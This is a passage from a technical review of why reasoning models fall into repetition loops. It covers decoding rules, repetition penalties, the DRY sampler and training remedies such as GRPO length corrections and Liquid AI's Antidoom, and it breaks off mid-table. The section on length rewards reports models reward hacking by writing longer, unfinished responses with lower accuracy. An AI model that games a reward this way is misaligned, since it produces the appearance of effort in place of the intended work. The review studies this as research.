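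Numerical loops are more persistent and still occurred on LoopBench at temperature 1, perhaps partly because some of the repetition is correct. The decimal expansion of 1/7 repeats 142857 forever, so a model that has worked it out should assign almost all the probability to the correct next digit each time, and temperature 1 does not change that probability. Duan and colleagues, citing earlier work, warn that higher temperatures can also make reasoning less accurate.

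Whether accuracy suffers depends on which tokens the sampling rule allows. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested six reasoning models on 123 problems from the AIME and HMMT mathematics contests. Under greedy decoding, the models solved 30.6% of the problems. On this set and a second one, 50–61% of greedy traces ended in a loop. The table shows how many problems the models solved under four rules that discard unlikely tokens before sampling.

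| Rule | Tokens kept | Temperature 0.6 | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p | the most probable, up to a total of 0.95 | 42.4% | 37.5% | 27.4% |
| Min-p | those at least a tenth as probable as the top token | 41.7% | 41.8% | 36.0% |
| Top-nσ | those with raw scores within one standard deviation of the highest | 41.2% | 39.6% | 40.2% |
| P-less | those at least as probable as two random draws are to match | 31.2% | 33.1% | 37.5% |

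Top-p degrades most at high temperatures because these tests apply temperature before the cut-off. Flattening the probabilities gives thousands of unlikely tokens a large combined share, so top-p includes many of them before it reaches its threshold. When the team made models write 16,000-token texts, top-p with a threshold of 0.9 kept a median of 2 tokens at temperature 1 and about 90,000 at temperature 2, where the resulting text was "word salad". A low loop rate at such temperatures is not an improvement, because the text avoids repetition only by being incoherent.

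Top-nσ keeps the same tokens at every temperature, because dividing all the raw scores by the same number shrinks the gaps and the standard deviation equally. It avoided the drop in accuracy, although 3–21% of its reasoning traces still looped. P-less does nearly as badly as greedy decoding at low temperatures and improves as the temperature rises. When only two tokens are possible, it keeps just the more probable one unless they tie, so at low temperatures it is probably close to greedy decoding.

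### The chance that a loop survives

Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, start with a loop that already exists and calculate its chance of continuing. As long as a model stays in a loop, every later step has a predictable context, which is simply more copies of the same text. The researchers can therefore feed the repeated text to the model and record the probability it gives to each next token of the loop. Multiplying these probabilities over one copy gives $Q$, the chance of completing that copy. The chance of surviving $m$ more copies is

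$$P(\text{at least } m \text{ more copies}) = Q_1 \times Q_2 \times \cdots \times Q_m$$

Small differences in $Q$ greatly change how long a loop lasts. If $Q$ stays at 0.99, a loop has a 37% chance of continuing for another 100 copies, but if it stays at 0.9, the chance is about 1 in 38,000. The average number of further copies is $Q/(1-Q)$, which is 99 when $Q$ is 0.99 and 9 when $Q$ is 0.9.

In a real loop, self-reinforcement usually raises $Q$ with each copy. Suppose the chance of leaving is 10% during the first copy and halves with each later copy. The chance never reaches zero, but it shrinks so fast that the loop has an 81% probability of continuing forever.

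### How a cut-off closes the exit

Top-p sampling can make it impossible for a model to leave a repetition loop. With a threshold of 0.9, a token with a probability of 0.9 or more meets the threshold by itself, so top-p discards every other token and rescales that token's probability to 1. Chen and Wang call this a lock. The model is stuck only if every position in the loop is locked, because at any unlocked position it can still sample a different token.

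Other decoding rules lock the model into a loop under different conditions. Min-p with a ratio of 0.1 locks when the second most probable token is less than a tenth as probable as the loop token. Greedy decoding locks whenever the loop token is the most probable, even if its probability is only 0.3. Sampling without a cut-off never locks, because every token keeps a nonzero probability.

A low temperature makes locking easier if it comes before the cut-off, as it does by default in the widely used Transformers library. Dividing the raw scores by a temperature of 0.7 also divides the logarithm of the odds between two tokens by 0.7. A probability of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, so with only two tokens in play the loop token now needs

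$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} \ge 0.7 \ln 9 = 1.54, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q \ge 0.823$$

A probability of 0.823 is always enough for a lock. If the remaining 0.177 is divided among several tokens, lowering the temperature shrinks each one's probability further, so the lock can occur when the loop token has a lower probability. At temperature 2, the loop token needs a probability of at least 0.988, which helps explain why higher temperatures free models from loops. By default, llama.cpp, which runs models on personal computers, applies the cut-off before temperature, so temperature has no effect on its locks.

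To see how often real models reach these levels, Chen and Wang repeated Wikipedia sentences, lines of dialogue and other short passages up to 200 times and recorded the probabilities that eleven open models gave them. The models had 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and included R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Depending on the model, it took 5 to 71 copies for half of the sentences to have a probability of at least 0.9 at every position. With top-p set to 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the passages were locked throughout the last ten copies, including 88% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Without a cut-off, none were. Because the researchers supplied the repetition, these figures don't measure how often models get this far by themselves.

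### Penalties that stay small and penalties that grow

The simplest repetition penalty, the presence penalty, subtracts a fixed amount from the raw score of each token already used, however often it has occurred. Chen and Wang show why this may not be enough. Subtracting $d$ from the loop token's raw score lowers its log-odds by at most $d$, so top-p with a threshold of 0.9 still locks if

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} - d \ge \ln 9 = 2.2$$

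Penalties of 1, 2 and 3 therefore only raise the locking point from 0.9 to 0.961, 0.985 and 0.9945. After 200 copies, the typical log-odds of the loop token in the eleven models ranged from 6 to 18, above what these penalties can offset. In ten of the eleven, a presence penalty of 1 left 77–100% of the passages locked. The calculation also tends to overstate the penalty's effect, because the alternatives to the loop token have often appeared in the text too and are then penalized as well.

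The frequency penalty subtracts a fixed amount for each time a token has occurred, so it grows with every copy. At 0.5 per occurrence, it takes 16 occurrences to bring log-odds of 10 below the locking point of 2.2, if the alternatives are new tokens. In the tests, a frequency penalty that counted the whole text left no passage locked at the end. But many programs count only recent text, and llama.cpp counts the last 64 tokens by default. A token that occurs once in a 30-token loop appears at most three times in that window, so its penalty cannot exceed 1.5. With this window, most passages stayed locked in ten of the eleven models.

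Because the frequency penalty grows with each occurrence, it also increasingly penalizes commas, common words and anything else that ordinary text reuses. Chen and Wang asked Llama-3.1-8B for tables, lists, JSON (a strict data format) and other structured text. Even a penalty of 0.1 per occurrence, counted over the whole text, cut the average share of requested items that the model produced from 66% to 43%. It also reduced the number of runs that looped until they reached the limit from 54 to 7 out of 360.

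### One setting, different strengths

The most common repetition penalty in open software is multiplicative. The program divides a used token's raw score by a constant θ if the score is positive and multiplies it by θ if the score is negative. Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, points out that this makes the penalty depend on an arbitrary zero point. Adding the same number to every raw score leaves all the probabilities unchanged but changes the penalty's effect.

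Suppose a used token has a score of 10 and an unused rival has 8. A penalty of 1.3 lowers the 10 to 7.7, so greedy decoding picks the rival. Now subtract 8 from both scores. The probabilities are the same as before, but the penalty only lowers 2 to 1.5 while the rival has 0, so greedy decoding keeps the used token. For a used token with a positive score $z$ and an unused rival that is $g$ points behind, the rival wins when

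$$g < z\left(1 - \frac{1}{\theta}\right)$$

Hollows ran five models twice at a repetition penalty of 1.3, adding 5 to every score in one run and subtracting 5 in the other. Between 58% and 96% of the greedy tokens differed between the runs, though most of these differences followed from earlier ones, since texts that diverge early stay different. Without a penalty, the runs were identical. Models also differ in where their scores usually fall relative to zero. The share of used tokens with positive scores was 17% in GPT-2 and 95% in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, so a penalty value that works well on one model is a poor guide to the right value for another.

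This penalty can also break formats that need repetition, such as JSON, which constantly reuses brackets, commas and quotation marks. When Hollows had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write JSON for 200 real specifications, 97% of the outputs were valid without a penalty, 95.5% at a penalty of 1.1 and 23% at 1.3. Converting the scores to log-probabilities before applying the penalty fixes the zero point, and it restored validity to 97% at 1.3. But the corrected version suppresses repetition less at the same setting, and on most of the models tested, no setting of it could match the original's effect at 1.3.

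Repetition penalties can also corrupt program code. In their study of neuron edits, Lazaridis and colleagues asked a small model, Gemma 4 E4B, to write a long Rust program. At a penalty of 1.30, 22 of 30 runs hit the 4,096-token limit, and at least 20 of those contained corrupted code. In one, the model replaced the standard command `writeln!`, which it had already used several times, with `writable!`, which doesn't exist. The penalty also changed refusals, turning "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus". At 1.15, all 30 programs were acceptable, and the 31B model had no trouble even at 1.30. The larger model may give correct tokens a wider lead over the alternatives, so the penalty changes fewer of its choices.

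### Penalising copied sequences

A more selective penalty would ignore tokens that merely recur and act only when the model copies a sequence. The DRY sampler does this. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, describe how it searches for an earlier passage that matches the end of the current text, then penalises the token that would extend the match. With the default settings in llama.cpp, a match of $n$ tokens, where $n$ is at least 2, costs that token

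$$0.8 \times 1.75^{\,n-2}$$

DRY subtracts 1.4 points from a token's score if the token would extend a match of three tokens, 4.3 points for a match of five and 70 for a match of ten. In tests on three small models, it reduced the share of steps that extended a copy of at least four tokens from 12.4% to 6.5%. A placebo that altered the scores equally often, but without checking for matches, only reduced the share to 12.1%, so random disturbance does not explain DRY's effect.

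DRY has a weakness on structured text. To protect formatting, a match can't extend across a newline, colon, quotation mark or asterisk, and DRY never penalises these "sequence breakers" themselves. Consider a loop made of this line:

> "status": "ok",

The DRY penalty also stays small for loops like this one. Almost every other token is a breaker, so no match gets long enough to trigger a noticeable penalty, however many times the line recurs. If the longest stretch between breakers is $g$ tokens, the match can't exceed $g-1$ tokens and the penalty can't exceed $0.8 \times 1.75^{\,g-3}$. When $g$ is 6, the maximum penalty is 4.3, so top-p with a threshold of 0.9 locks once the log-odds reach 6.5. Typical log-odds passed that level in ten of Chen and Wang's eleven models. When $g$ is 8, the maximum is 13.1 and locking is certain only once the log-odds reach 15.3, which just two models passed.

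To test this, Chen and Wang inserted a colon at regular intervals into ordinary sentences and repeated the result. With a colon after every six tokens, DRY failed to unlock 61% of the loops that top-p had locked; with one after every eight, it failed to unlock 0.2%. When they inserted semicolons, which are not breakers, DRY unlocked every loop. In texts that six models wrote freely, 199 loops survived DRY, and none had more than seven tokens between breakers.

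Their repair adds a penalty based on the number of copies. It counts how many times the last 24 tokens, including breakers, have already occurred with the same token following. The penalty starts at 0.8 on a count of two and triples with each further recurrence, to 2.4, 7.2 and 21.6. It soon grows large enough to stop even a loop with very short stretches between breakers. The table shows the results for 1,800 structured texts, each limited to 3,000 tokens, from five models.

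| Sampler | Texts with a loop | Texts in which a loop reached the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' recommended settings | 348 | 319 |
| With DRY | 167 | 150 |
| With the count penalty alone | 92 | 1 |
| With DRY and the count penalty | 34 | 0 |

The combined version counts copies that have already been generated, so some loops still begin. These loops ended after a median of six repetitions on Qwen3-4B and five on Llama-3.1-8B.

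### Costs in mathematics and copying

DRY is less suitable for mathematical reasoning. The next table shows its effect on accuracy in Chen and Wang's tests, in percentage points.

| Model and test | Accuracy at recommended settings | Change with DRY | Change with the count penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 94.4% | −2.5 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 83.0% | −14.2 | +0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 83.4% | −5.1 | −0.2 |
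| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 50.2% | −11.4 | −1.0 |

The changes with the count penalty alone are small enough to be due to chance. The damage comes from the part of DRY that responds to the length of a match, because a derivation has to copy expressions from one line to the next. In one case, Qwen3-4B derived (a + 5)(b + 2) and then gave (a + 5)(a + 2) as its answer. Of the 85 MATH-500 problems this model got wrong because of DRY, 58 ended at the token limit. A penalty meant to prevent endless text can therefore keep a model from finishing, perhaps because the model has to keep finding new ways to write the same expression.

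Weidmann and colleagues found no measurable loss on GSM8K, but they used Llama-3-70B, a much larger model, and GSM8K is the easier test. They also applied DRY over a shorter range of preceding text, but this accounts for only part of the difference, since Qwen3-4B still lost 9.2 points on MATH-500 with the same range.

Copying on request suffers even more. Chen and Wang asked two models to repeat a sentence, a paragraph or a chorus a set number of times. The models succeeded in more than 90% of attempts at the recommended settings and in about 10% with DRY. In a stricter version of the test, the count penalty alone recovered about half of the loss. No penalty of this kind can distinguish a requested copy from an unwanted one, because the tokens are the same in both cases.

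### Making the model stop

Instead of discouraging repetition, a decoding rule can encourage the model to end its response. Zhang and colleagues tried this because the end-of-sequence token was usually among the top five candidates at the end of a loop cycle. They divide that token's raw score by a number $T$ below 1 and leave all other scores alone:

$$z'_{\text{end}} = \frac{z_{\text{end}}}{T}$$

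With $T = 0.8$, a score of 12 becomes 15, and the token's odds relative to every other token rise about twentyfold. The table compares this with budget forcing, a method from the s1 project that ends the reasoning trace at a set number of tokens and makes the model answer. Each cell gives accuracy and average response length.

| Model | No intervention | Budget forcing | Rescaled end token |
|---|---|---|---|
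| s1, 7B | 77.0%, 4,843 tokens | 77.2%, 3,591 tokens | 77.0%, 1,984 tokens |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 80.6%, 5,870 tokens | 81.0%, 3,162 tokens | 81.1%, 2,616 tokens |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 88.2%, 4,078 tokens | 88.0%, 2,840 tokens | 89.0%, 2,547 tokens |

Rescaling cut the average response length by 38–59% without reducing accuracy. These averages cover all responses, so they don't show how many loops the method ended. Some of the reduction may come from shorter final checks in runs that were going well.

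The method shares a flaw with the multiplicative penalty, because its effect also depends on where zero falls among a model's raw scores. If the end token's score is negative, dividing it by 0.8 lowers it, for example from −12 to −15, and makes stopping less likely. Adding a fixed amount to the score would avoid this.

Budget forcing ends the trace but doesn't always keep the response short. When Zhang and colleagues limited the trace to 500 tokens, the whole response often ran to 2,000 or more, which was longer than with a limit of 1,000. A model that has to stop reasoning early may continue in the section meant for its final solution. A fixed budget also cuts off the trace at the same point whether the model is repeating a paragraph or writing the last step of a proof.

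Roush and colleagues instead disabled the end-of-sequence token and made ten models write 16,000 tokens of fiction. At temperature 1 with top-p, 95% of the texts ended in a loop. In a second version, nine of the models could stop at any point, and the researchers asked them to continue each time they did. The share of texts ending in a loop fell to 50%. Being able to finish one passage and start another therefore seems to prevent many loops, although the repeated requests to continue may also have helped by interrupting the text.

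### How much of the cause lies in decoding

Locks account for less of the repetition than the theory might suggest. Chen and Wang removed the sampling cut-offs from two models and kept the temperature at 0.6, which makes a lock impossible. The table shows how many of 360 structured texts still looped until they reached the 3,000-token limit.

| Setting | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.6 with the recommended cut-offs | 59 | 54 |
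| Temperature 0.6 without cut-offs | 53 | 40 |
| Temperature 1 without cut-offs | 24 | 0 |

Most of the loops continued without a lock, because a near-zero chance of leaving has nearly the same effect over 3,000 tokens. Raising the temperature made a bigger difference. On Llama-3.1-8B, it removed every loop that reached the limit, but the model produced only 47% of the requested items, compared with 66% at the recommended settings.

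Roush and colleagues reached a similar result by changing several sampling rules so that each always kept at least two tokens, which rules out a lock. At temperature 1, this did almost nothing, because a second token with a probability of one in a million is almost never picked. At temperature 2, the same change cut the loops under top-nσ from 75% to 2% without making the text worse. The change was no use for coding agents, which have to type exact commands. At that temperature, their malformed commands rose from 0.06 to 9.6 per attempt.

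The near-certainty that a loop will continue comes from the model and its task. With the same sampling rules and prompts, Qwen3-4B looped in 15.6% of Chen and Wang's texts and the larger, newer Qwen3.6-35B in 4.5%. Qwen3-4B looped in 21% of structured texts and in none of its prose. Decoding affects how easily a model leaves a loop. None of these experiments explains why the model gives the loop so much probability, and Chen and Wang's calculation begins only after the first copies exist.

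Stopping a loop also doesn't guarantee that the model solves the problem. Adding DRY and the count penalty to Qwen3-4B eliminated all 59 loops that had reached the 3,000-token limit, but only about 12 more of the 360 runs finished their reasoning and went on to an answer. That limit is tight for a reasoning model, so some of the others may have needed more tokens. In the fiction test, DRY reduced the loops at temperature 1 from 95–100% to 27–38%, but another language model's ratings of the texts changed by at most 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

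The Gemma 4 models show how much the outcome can vary. Lazaridis and colleagues repeated their long-list test on the unedited models with a multiplicative penalty of 1.15. The rows without a penalty give the earlier results for comparison, and each row again covers 48 runs.

| Model | Penalty | Loop | Endless self-correction | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26B | none | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| 26B | 1.15 | 13 | 6 | 29 |
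| 31B | none | 26 | 6 | 16 |
| 31B | 1.15 | 13 | 17 | 18 |

The penalty doubled the number of finished runs in the 26B model. In the 31B model it halved the number of loops, but cases of endless self-correction rose by nearly as many, and only two more runs finished.

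## Training experiments: example data, rewards and preference tuning

Training can change the high probability that a model gives to a loop, whereas decoding rules work around it. Researchers have tried changing the traces that the model imitates, the rewards for its own attempts, and the choice of a single token where a loop begins.

### Imitating short and long traces

Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models of several sizes trained on two versions of the s1 data, one with reasoning traces generated by Google's Gemini and the other with much longer traces generated by DeepSeek-R1. They used GPT-4o-mini to check the models' wrong answers on MATH500 for sentences repeated well over ten times. Training on the longer traces led to more repetition, and smaller models repeated themselves more than larger ones. Over 60% of the wrong answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on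 the longer traces were repetitive.

That share covers only wrong answers. The 1.5B model trained on the short traces solved 43% of MATH500. If the version trained on the long traces did about as well, roughly a third of all its responses were repetitive.

The researchers conclude that long traces severely hurt efficiency. Accuracy improved, however, as their own results for the larger models show.

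| Model size | MATH500, short traces | MATH500, long traces | AIME, short traces | AIME, long traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 57.9% | 63.0% | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| 7B | 74.0% | 77.0% | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| 14B | 79.4% | 84.0% | 23.3% | 30.0% |
| 32B | 87.0% | 89.6% | 36.7% | 43.3% |

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because R1's traces were also higher quality and often showed the model stopping to reconsider. Training on full and shortened versions of the same R1 traces would be a cleaner test.

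### Why imitation may teach stopping poorly

Zhang and colleagues start their explanation from the fact that each trace contains only one end-of-sequence token. Every other token teaches the model not to stop at that point. This imbalance alone wouldn't make a model stop too rarely, because a student that learned perfectly would stop as often as its teacher.

The explanation works better if the student can't tell when a trace is finished. By the same reasoning as in the proposition about hard and easy steps, such a student would give the end token its average frequency in the training data, which is 1 in 500 for traces of 500 tokens and 1 in 10,000 for traces of 10,000. Greedy decoding would never pick a token that unlikely. This version predicts more trouble with long traces and with small models, and Zhang and colleagues found both.

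But real student models do learn something about where to stop, since the end token was usually among the five most probable candidates at the end of a loop cycle. Imitating long traces also doesn't have to produce frequent loops. The 7B OpenThinker3 model, also trained by imitation, looped in only 10% of greedy AIME responses. Giving the end token more weight during fine-tuning, with the same traces, would test the explanation directly.

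Pipis and colleagues suggest that future work could change the traces instead. It would find the points where the student predicts the teacher's text poorly and add a short hint there to make the next step easier to learn.

### How GRPO spreads a penalty over a response

Reinforcement learning acts on the model's own attempts, including the ones that loop. Most of the experiments here use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the method behind DeepSeek-R1, or a variant of it. For each problem, the model writes a group of $G$ responses, and response $i$ gets a reward $R_i$, usually 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if not. The method then calculates how much better or worse each response did than its group:

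$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

This number, the advantage, applies to every token in the response. If four of eight responses are correct, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so correct responses get an advantage of 1 and wrong ones −1. Leaving out a safeguard that limits the size of each update, training moves the model in the direction

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{L_i} \sum_{t=1}^{L_i} A_i \, \nabla \log p_{i,t}$$

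where $L_i$ is the length of response $i$ and $p_{i,t}$ is the probability of its token $t$.

Dividing by $L_i$ causes a length bias, described in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). A wrong answer of 500 tokens gets −1/500, or −0.002, per token. A wrong answer of 10,000 tokens gets −0.0001 per token, so training discourages each of its tokens a twentieth as strongly. Among correct answers, the division favours short ones. A model can therefore come to write shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones.

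The bias matters most at the start of a loop. Training changes a token's raw score in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so the score changes 5,000 times as much at a probability of 0.5 as at 0.9999. The penalty therefore does almost nothing inside an established loop, where probabilities are close to 1. It acts mainly where the model was still uncertain, such as at the token that began the loop, and a longer loop weakens the penalty on that token.

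Liu, Chen and colleagues also examined five open-source implementations of PPO, an older method, and found that all five divide by response length, although PPO's formula doesn't. Their own variant of GRPO, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), replaces $L_i$ with a constant and drops the standard deviation. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics with both methods. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the rewards had nearly levelled off. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers much shorter, with similar accuracy. The experiment tested both changes together, so it can't separate their effects, and it measured length, not repetition.

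### How much the length bias matters

Later tests suggest the bias has only a small effect on scores. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on either only its wrong answers or only its correct ones, which should make the bias as visible as possible. Removing the bias changed accuracy on two contest benchmarks by less than two points in every case.

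The same experiment also measured length indirectly. When the researchers limited responses to 8,192 tokens, the model trained on wrong answers lost 5.3 points on AIME 2024 and the one trained on correct answers lost 3.8, which fits the prediction that learning only from wrong answers makes responses longer. When they removed the bias, the losses were 4.9 and 3.7 points, so most of the difference must have had a cause other than the bias.

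Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that the bias is minor in GRPO because correct and wrong responses roughly balance each other. They find a much larger effect in GSPO, a related method that limits the size of an update by accepting or discarding whole responses. With common settings, GSPO discards more wrong responses than correct ones, so the remaining updates come mostly from correct responses, where the bias favours brevity. When they trained a model that reads images and text, its responses got longer under GRPO and much shorter under GSPO, with all other settings the same.

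The correction multiplies each response's contribution by its length. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, this raised the average response length from 6,757 to 11,014 tokens and accuracy on AIME 2024 from 76.7% to 83.6%. Removing the division by length made wrong answers shorter in one method and responses longer in another. The bias is real, but its direction depends on the rest of the method, so it can't explain endless text in general. The training data also mattered, because adding harder mathematics problems to the image data stopped the collapse under GSPO.

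### When every attempt is wrong

Rewarding only correct answers has a more basic weakness on hard problems. If all the responses to a problem are wrong, every reward equals the group's mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing. Mu and colleagues sampled eight responses to each of 40,000 mathematics problems in a training set. Only 46.9% of the problems produced a mix of correct and wrong answers. For the rest, the responses were either all correct or all wrong.

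On the hopeless problems, runs that loop until the token limit have no effect on training, and neither do runs where the model gives up after 300 tokens. Most models loop more on harder problems, so this reward gives no feedback on many of the runs where stopping would help most.

Adding a term for length restores the signal. Zhang and colleagues subtract up to 0.1 from the reward in proportion to the response's length. Suppose two responses to a problem are both wrong, but one uses a fifth of the token limit and the other uses all of it. Their rewards are −0.02 and −0.10, with a mean of −0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.04. The advantages are therefore +1 and −1, as large as those between correct and wrong answers in the earlier example, so even a small penalty can have a large effect when the rewards would otherwise be equal.

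### Rewards for writing more

The same arithmetic can work in the wrong direction. Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, tried to encourage deeper reasoning by rewarding length:

$$R = \frac{L}{L_{\max}} + \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if correct} \\ -1 & \text{if wrong} \end{cases}$$

Under this formula, a wrong answer that uses a tenth of the maximum length gets −0.9, while one that loops until it reaches the limit gets 0. A correct answer gets a higher reward than either, but a model that can't find one can raise its reward only by writing more.

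Responses grew longer, fewer of them finished within the limit, and accuracy fell. The researchers describe this as reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. They tracked length and completion but did not count loops, so some of the extra text may have been new attempts.

They also tried leaving unfinished responses out of training, because a response cut off at the length limit may have contained good reasoning. Responses grew only slightly longer, but accuracy still fell. Excluding these responses also means that training does not penalize loops that reach the limit.

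One of their rewards made responses longer without a clear loss of accuracy. It gave credit for words such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively", up to 20 per response. Liu, Chen and colleagues found "wait" and similar self-corrections in the output of DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, so reinforcement learning didn't introduce them. R1-Zero wrote more of them, but responses that contained them weren't necessarily more accurate.

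### Shorter traces and unchanged loops

Reinforcement learning often shortens the traces of distilled models even when the reward does not depend on length. Zhang and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with and without their length penalty, limiting each response to 4,096 tokens, and tested both versions on MATH500.

| Training | Accuracy | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 80.6% | 5,770 |
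| Reinforcement learning | 77.2% | 1,929 |
| Reinforcement learning with length penalty | 80.4% | 1,105 |

Zhang and colleagues also found far fewer repetitive wrong answers in their models trained by reinforcement learning than in the distilled ones, though some of these models had different starting points.

Chen and colleagues trained the same 1.5B model, and its traces got slightly shorter while its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 28.7% to 39.3%. They suggest that it dropped redundant steps it had copied from its teacher. In another experiment, a 7B model that began with short traces wrote longer ones as training progressed, while one that began with long traces from R1 did not. Whether reinforcement learning shortens traces therefore depends partly on their initial length.

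Microsoft's Phi-4 models are the counterexample, since Phi-4-reasoning-plus looped about as often on AIME as Phi-4-reasoning despite its additional reinforcement learning. That training was light, which may fully explain the result. But these models often loop after presenting an answer, and the loop may not lower the reward if the grading program finds a correct answer earlier in the text.

Shorter traces also don't necessarily mean fewer loops. Mu and colleagues added a brevity reward that applied only to problems the model already solved at least three-quarters of the time. It cut average response length by 26%, compared with 6% from a lower token limit alone. The reduction came from training on problems the model could solve, so it provides little evidence about runs that never finish.

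### Penalties for repetition

A reward can also target repetition directly. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), which trains small reasoning models with GRPO, uses the share of a response's n-grams that are duplicates:

$$1 - \frac{\text{number of distinct n-grams}}{\text{total number of n-grams}}$$

If a response contains 1,000 n-grams and only 400 are distinct, its share of repeated n-grams is 0.6. When this share exceeds a threshold, the reward falls in proportion. According to the paper, the penalty speeds up early training by steering the model away from responses that carry little information. The share tends to rise with length in any text, so the penalty also partly penalizes length.

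*ReasonXL* (2026) trains models to reason in German, French, Italian and Spanish. It penalises sequences of one to five tokens repeated back to back, single tokens that make up more than 15% of the text, and runs of four or more identical characters. The last rule would also penalise the number 10000. The rules would catch a model that writes "n" 900 times but miss most repeated paragraphs, because each cycle is far longer than five tokens. A model trained against such a penalty could therefore stop producing short cycles and keep producing long ones.

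Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, a January 2026 announcement of a small reasoning model, gives loop rates after each stage of training.

| Stage | Responses with loops |
|---|---|
| Mid-training, which included reasoning traces | 15.74% |
| Imitation of reasoning traces | 14.98% |
| Preference tuning | 4.32% |
| Reinforcement learning with an n-gram penalty | 0.36% |

Most of the drop came before the repetition penalty. In preference tuning, developers train the model on pairs of responses to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. For each prompt, Liquid AI generated five sampled responses and one greedy response. Another language model scored them, and the highest-scoring one became the preferred response. If any response looped, it became the rejected one regardless of its score. If none looped, the lowest-scoring response was rejected.

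The last stage removed most of the remaining loops, but it also rewarded correct answers, and the n-gram penalty applied only early on. No run omitted the penalty, so its contribution is unknown. The small change from 15.74% to 14.98% suggests that imitating more traces has little effect on looping.

### Retraining the token that starts a loop

A preference between two whole responses covers thousands of tokens, most of which have nothing to do with the loop. Liquid AI's Antidoom (July 2026) trains on one token per example. Its steps are as follows:

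1. The model answers prompts that tend to cause loops, at a low temperature.
2. A program looks for a passage that repeats at least four times and covers at least 60 characters.
3. It marks the first token of the first repeat as the rejected token.
4. From the model's own most probable alternatives at that position, it keeps up to 20 plausible tokens as preferred ones.
5. It balances the examples so that a few common tokens don't dominate, because suppressing those too strongly damages reasoning.
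6. Training raises the preferred tokens relative to the rejected one.

In the earlier example of a verbatim loop, "So I need a prime above 90, and 91 is odd, so let me check 91," the rejected token would be the "So" that begins the second copy. The preferred tokens might include "Since" or "91", which could each begin a new step. Using several alternatives avoids replacing one overused token with another. The training method, called final token preference optimization, also keeps the raw scores close to their original values, with a looser constraint on the preferred and rejected tokens than on the rest of the vocabulary.

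In an early version of Liquid AI's LFM2.5-2.6B, loops most often began with the tokens "the" (11.4%), "So" (4.5%), "Alternatively" (3.2%), "Wait" (2.6%) and "But" (2.5%). The last four, which are restart words, together began only about one loop in eight, so a rule against "Wait" alone would miss most loops. These percentages depend on where the program places the start of the first repeat, and "the" is common in any English text.

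Antidoom reduced the loop rate from 10.2% to 1.4% in the 2.6B model and, under greedy decoding, from 22.9% to 1% in Qwen3.5-4B. Both models also scored higher on Liquid AI's benchmarks. Generating the examples for the 2.6B model took about an hour on eight GPUs, and training took another hour or two on one.

Training for too long damages the model and often creates new loops. Liquid AI usually stops when the preferred tokens score higher than the rejected one in 35% of the examples, which has typically reduced loop rates from 20–30% to 1–2%. The rejected token still scores higher in most examples, but small changes earlier in a response may be enough to keep the model from reaching the point where the loop started. After the first round of training, other tokens can start loops elsewhere, so a second round targets those.

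The loop rates measured after training may be too low, because Antidoom's detector misses many loops, particularly lists that collapse into one repeated entry. Training on the loops a detector finds could leave the ones it misses untouched. Having human readers count loops before and after training would show whether, and by how much, looping fell.

Liquid AI had already used a similar stage in LFM2.5-8B-A1B, a model it released in May 2026. It added a small reward term during that model's reinforcement learning to discourage excessive use of restart words such as "Wait".

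### The best temperature after the repair

Before the repair, both of Liquid AI's test models scored better at higher temperatures, where they looped less. After the repair, they scored best with nearly greedy decoding and got worse as the temperature approached 1. Liquid AI concludes that the usual advice to run reasoning models at higher temperatures may be based more on the reduction in looping than on any benefit from exploring different solutions.

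That is plausible for these two models, which have 2.6 and 4 billion parameters. It also fits the graph experiment in which changing the training walks removed all greedy loops and brought greedy accuracy to 100%. A model that must try several approaches before finding one that works might still benefit from some randomness.

### Rewarding the useful part of a trace

Antidoom works only on traces that contain a visible loop. In other failed traces, the model finds the right answer, keeps checking and ends up with a wrong one. GRPO would penalise every token of such a trace, including those that led to the right answer. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) introduces DASH, a method that divides the trace at each point where the model states an answer, such as "the answer is 97", and rewards or penalises each segment separately.

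Suppose a model looking for the smallest prime above 90 answers 91, then 97, then 97 again and finally 93. The segment that leads from 91 to 97 gets full credit. The segment that leads to the second 97 gets less because it only confirms the answer. The segment that leads to 93 gets a penalty that grows with its length. The text before the first answer gets a small positive reward because the trace reached the right answer at one point. The whole trace also gets partial credit, which is smaller when more of the text comes after the model abandons the right answer, as a share of the total.

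The table shows results for Nemotron-4B, a small reasoning model from NVIDIA. The average covers four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|
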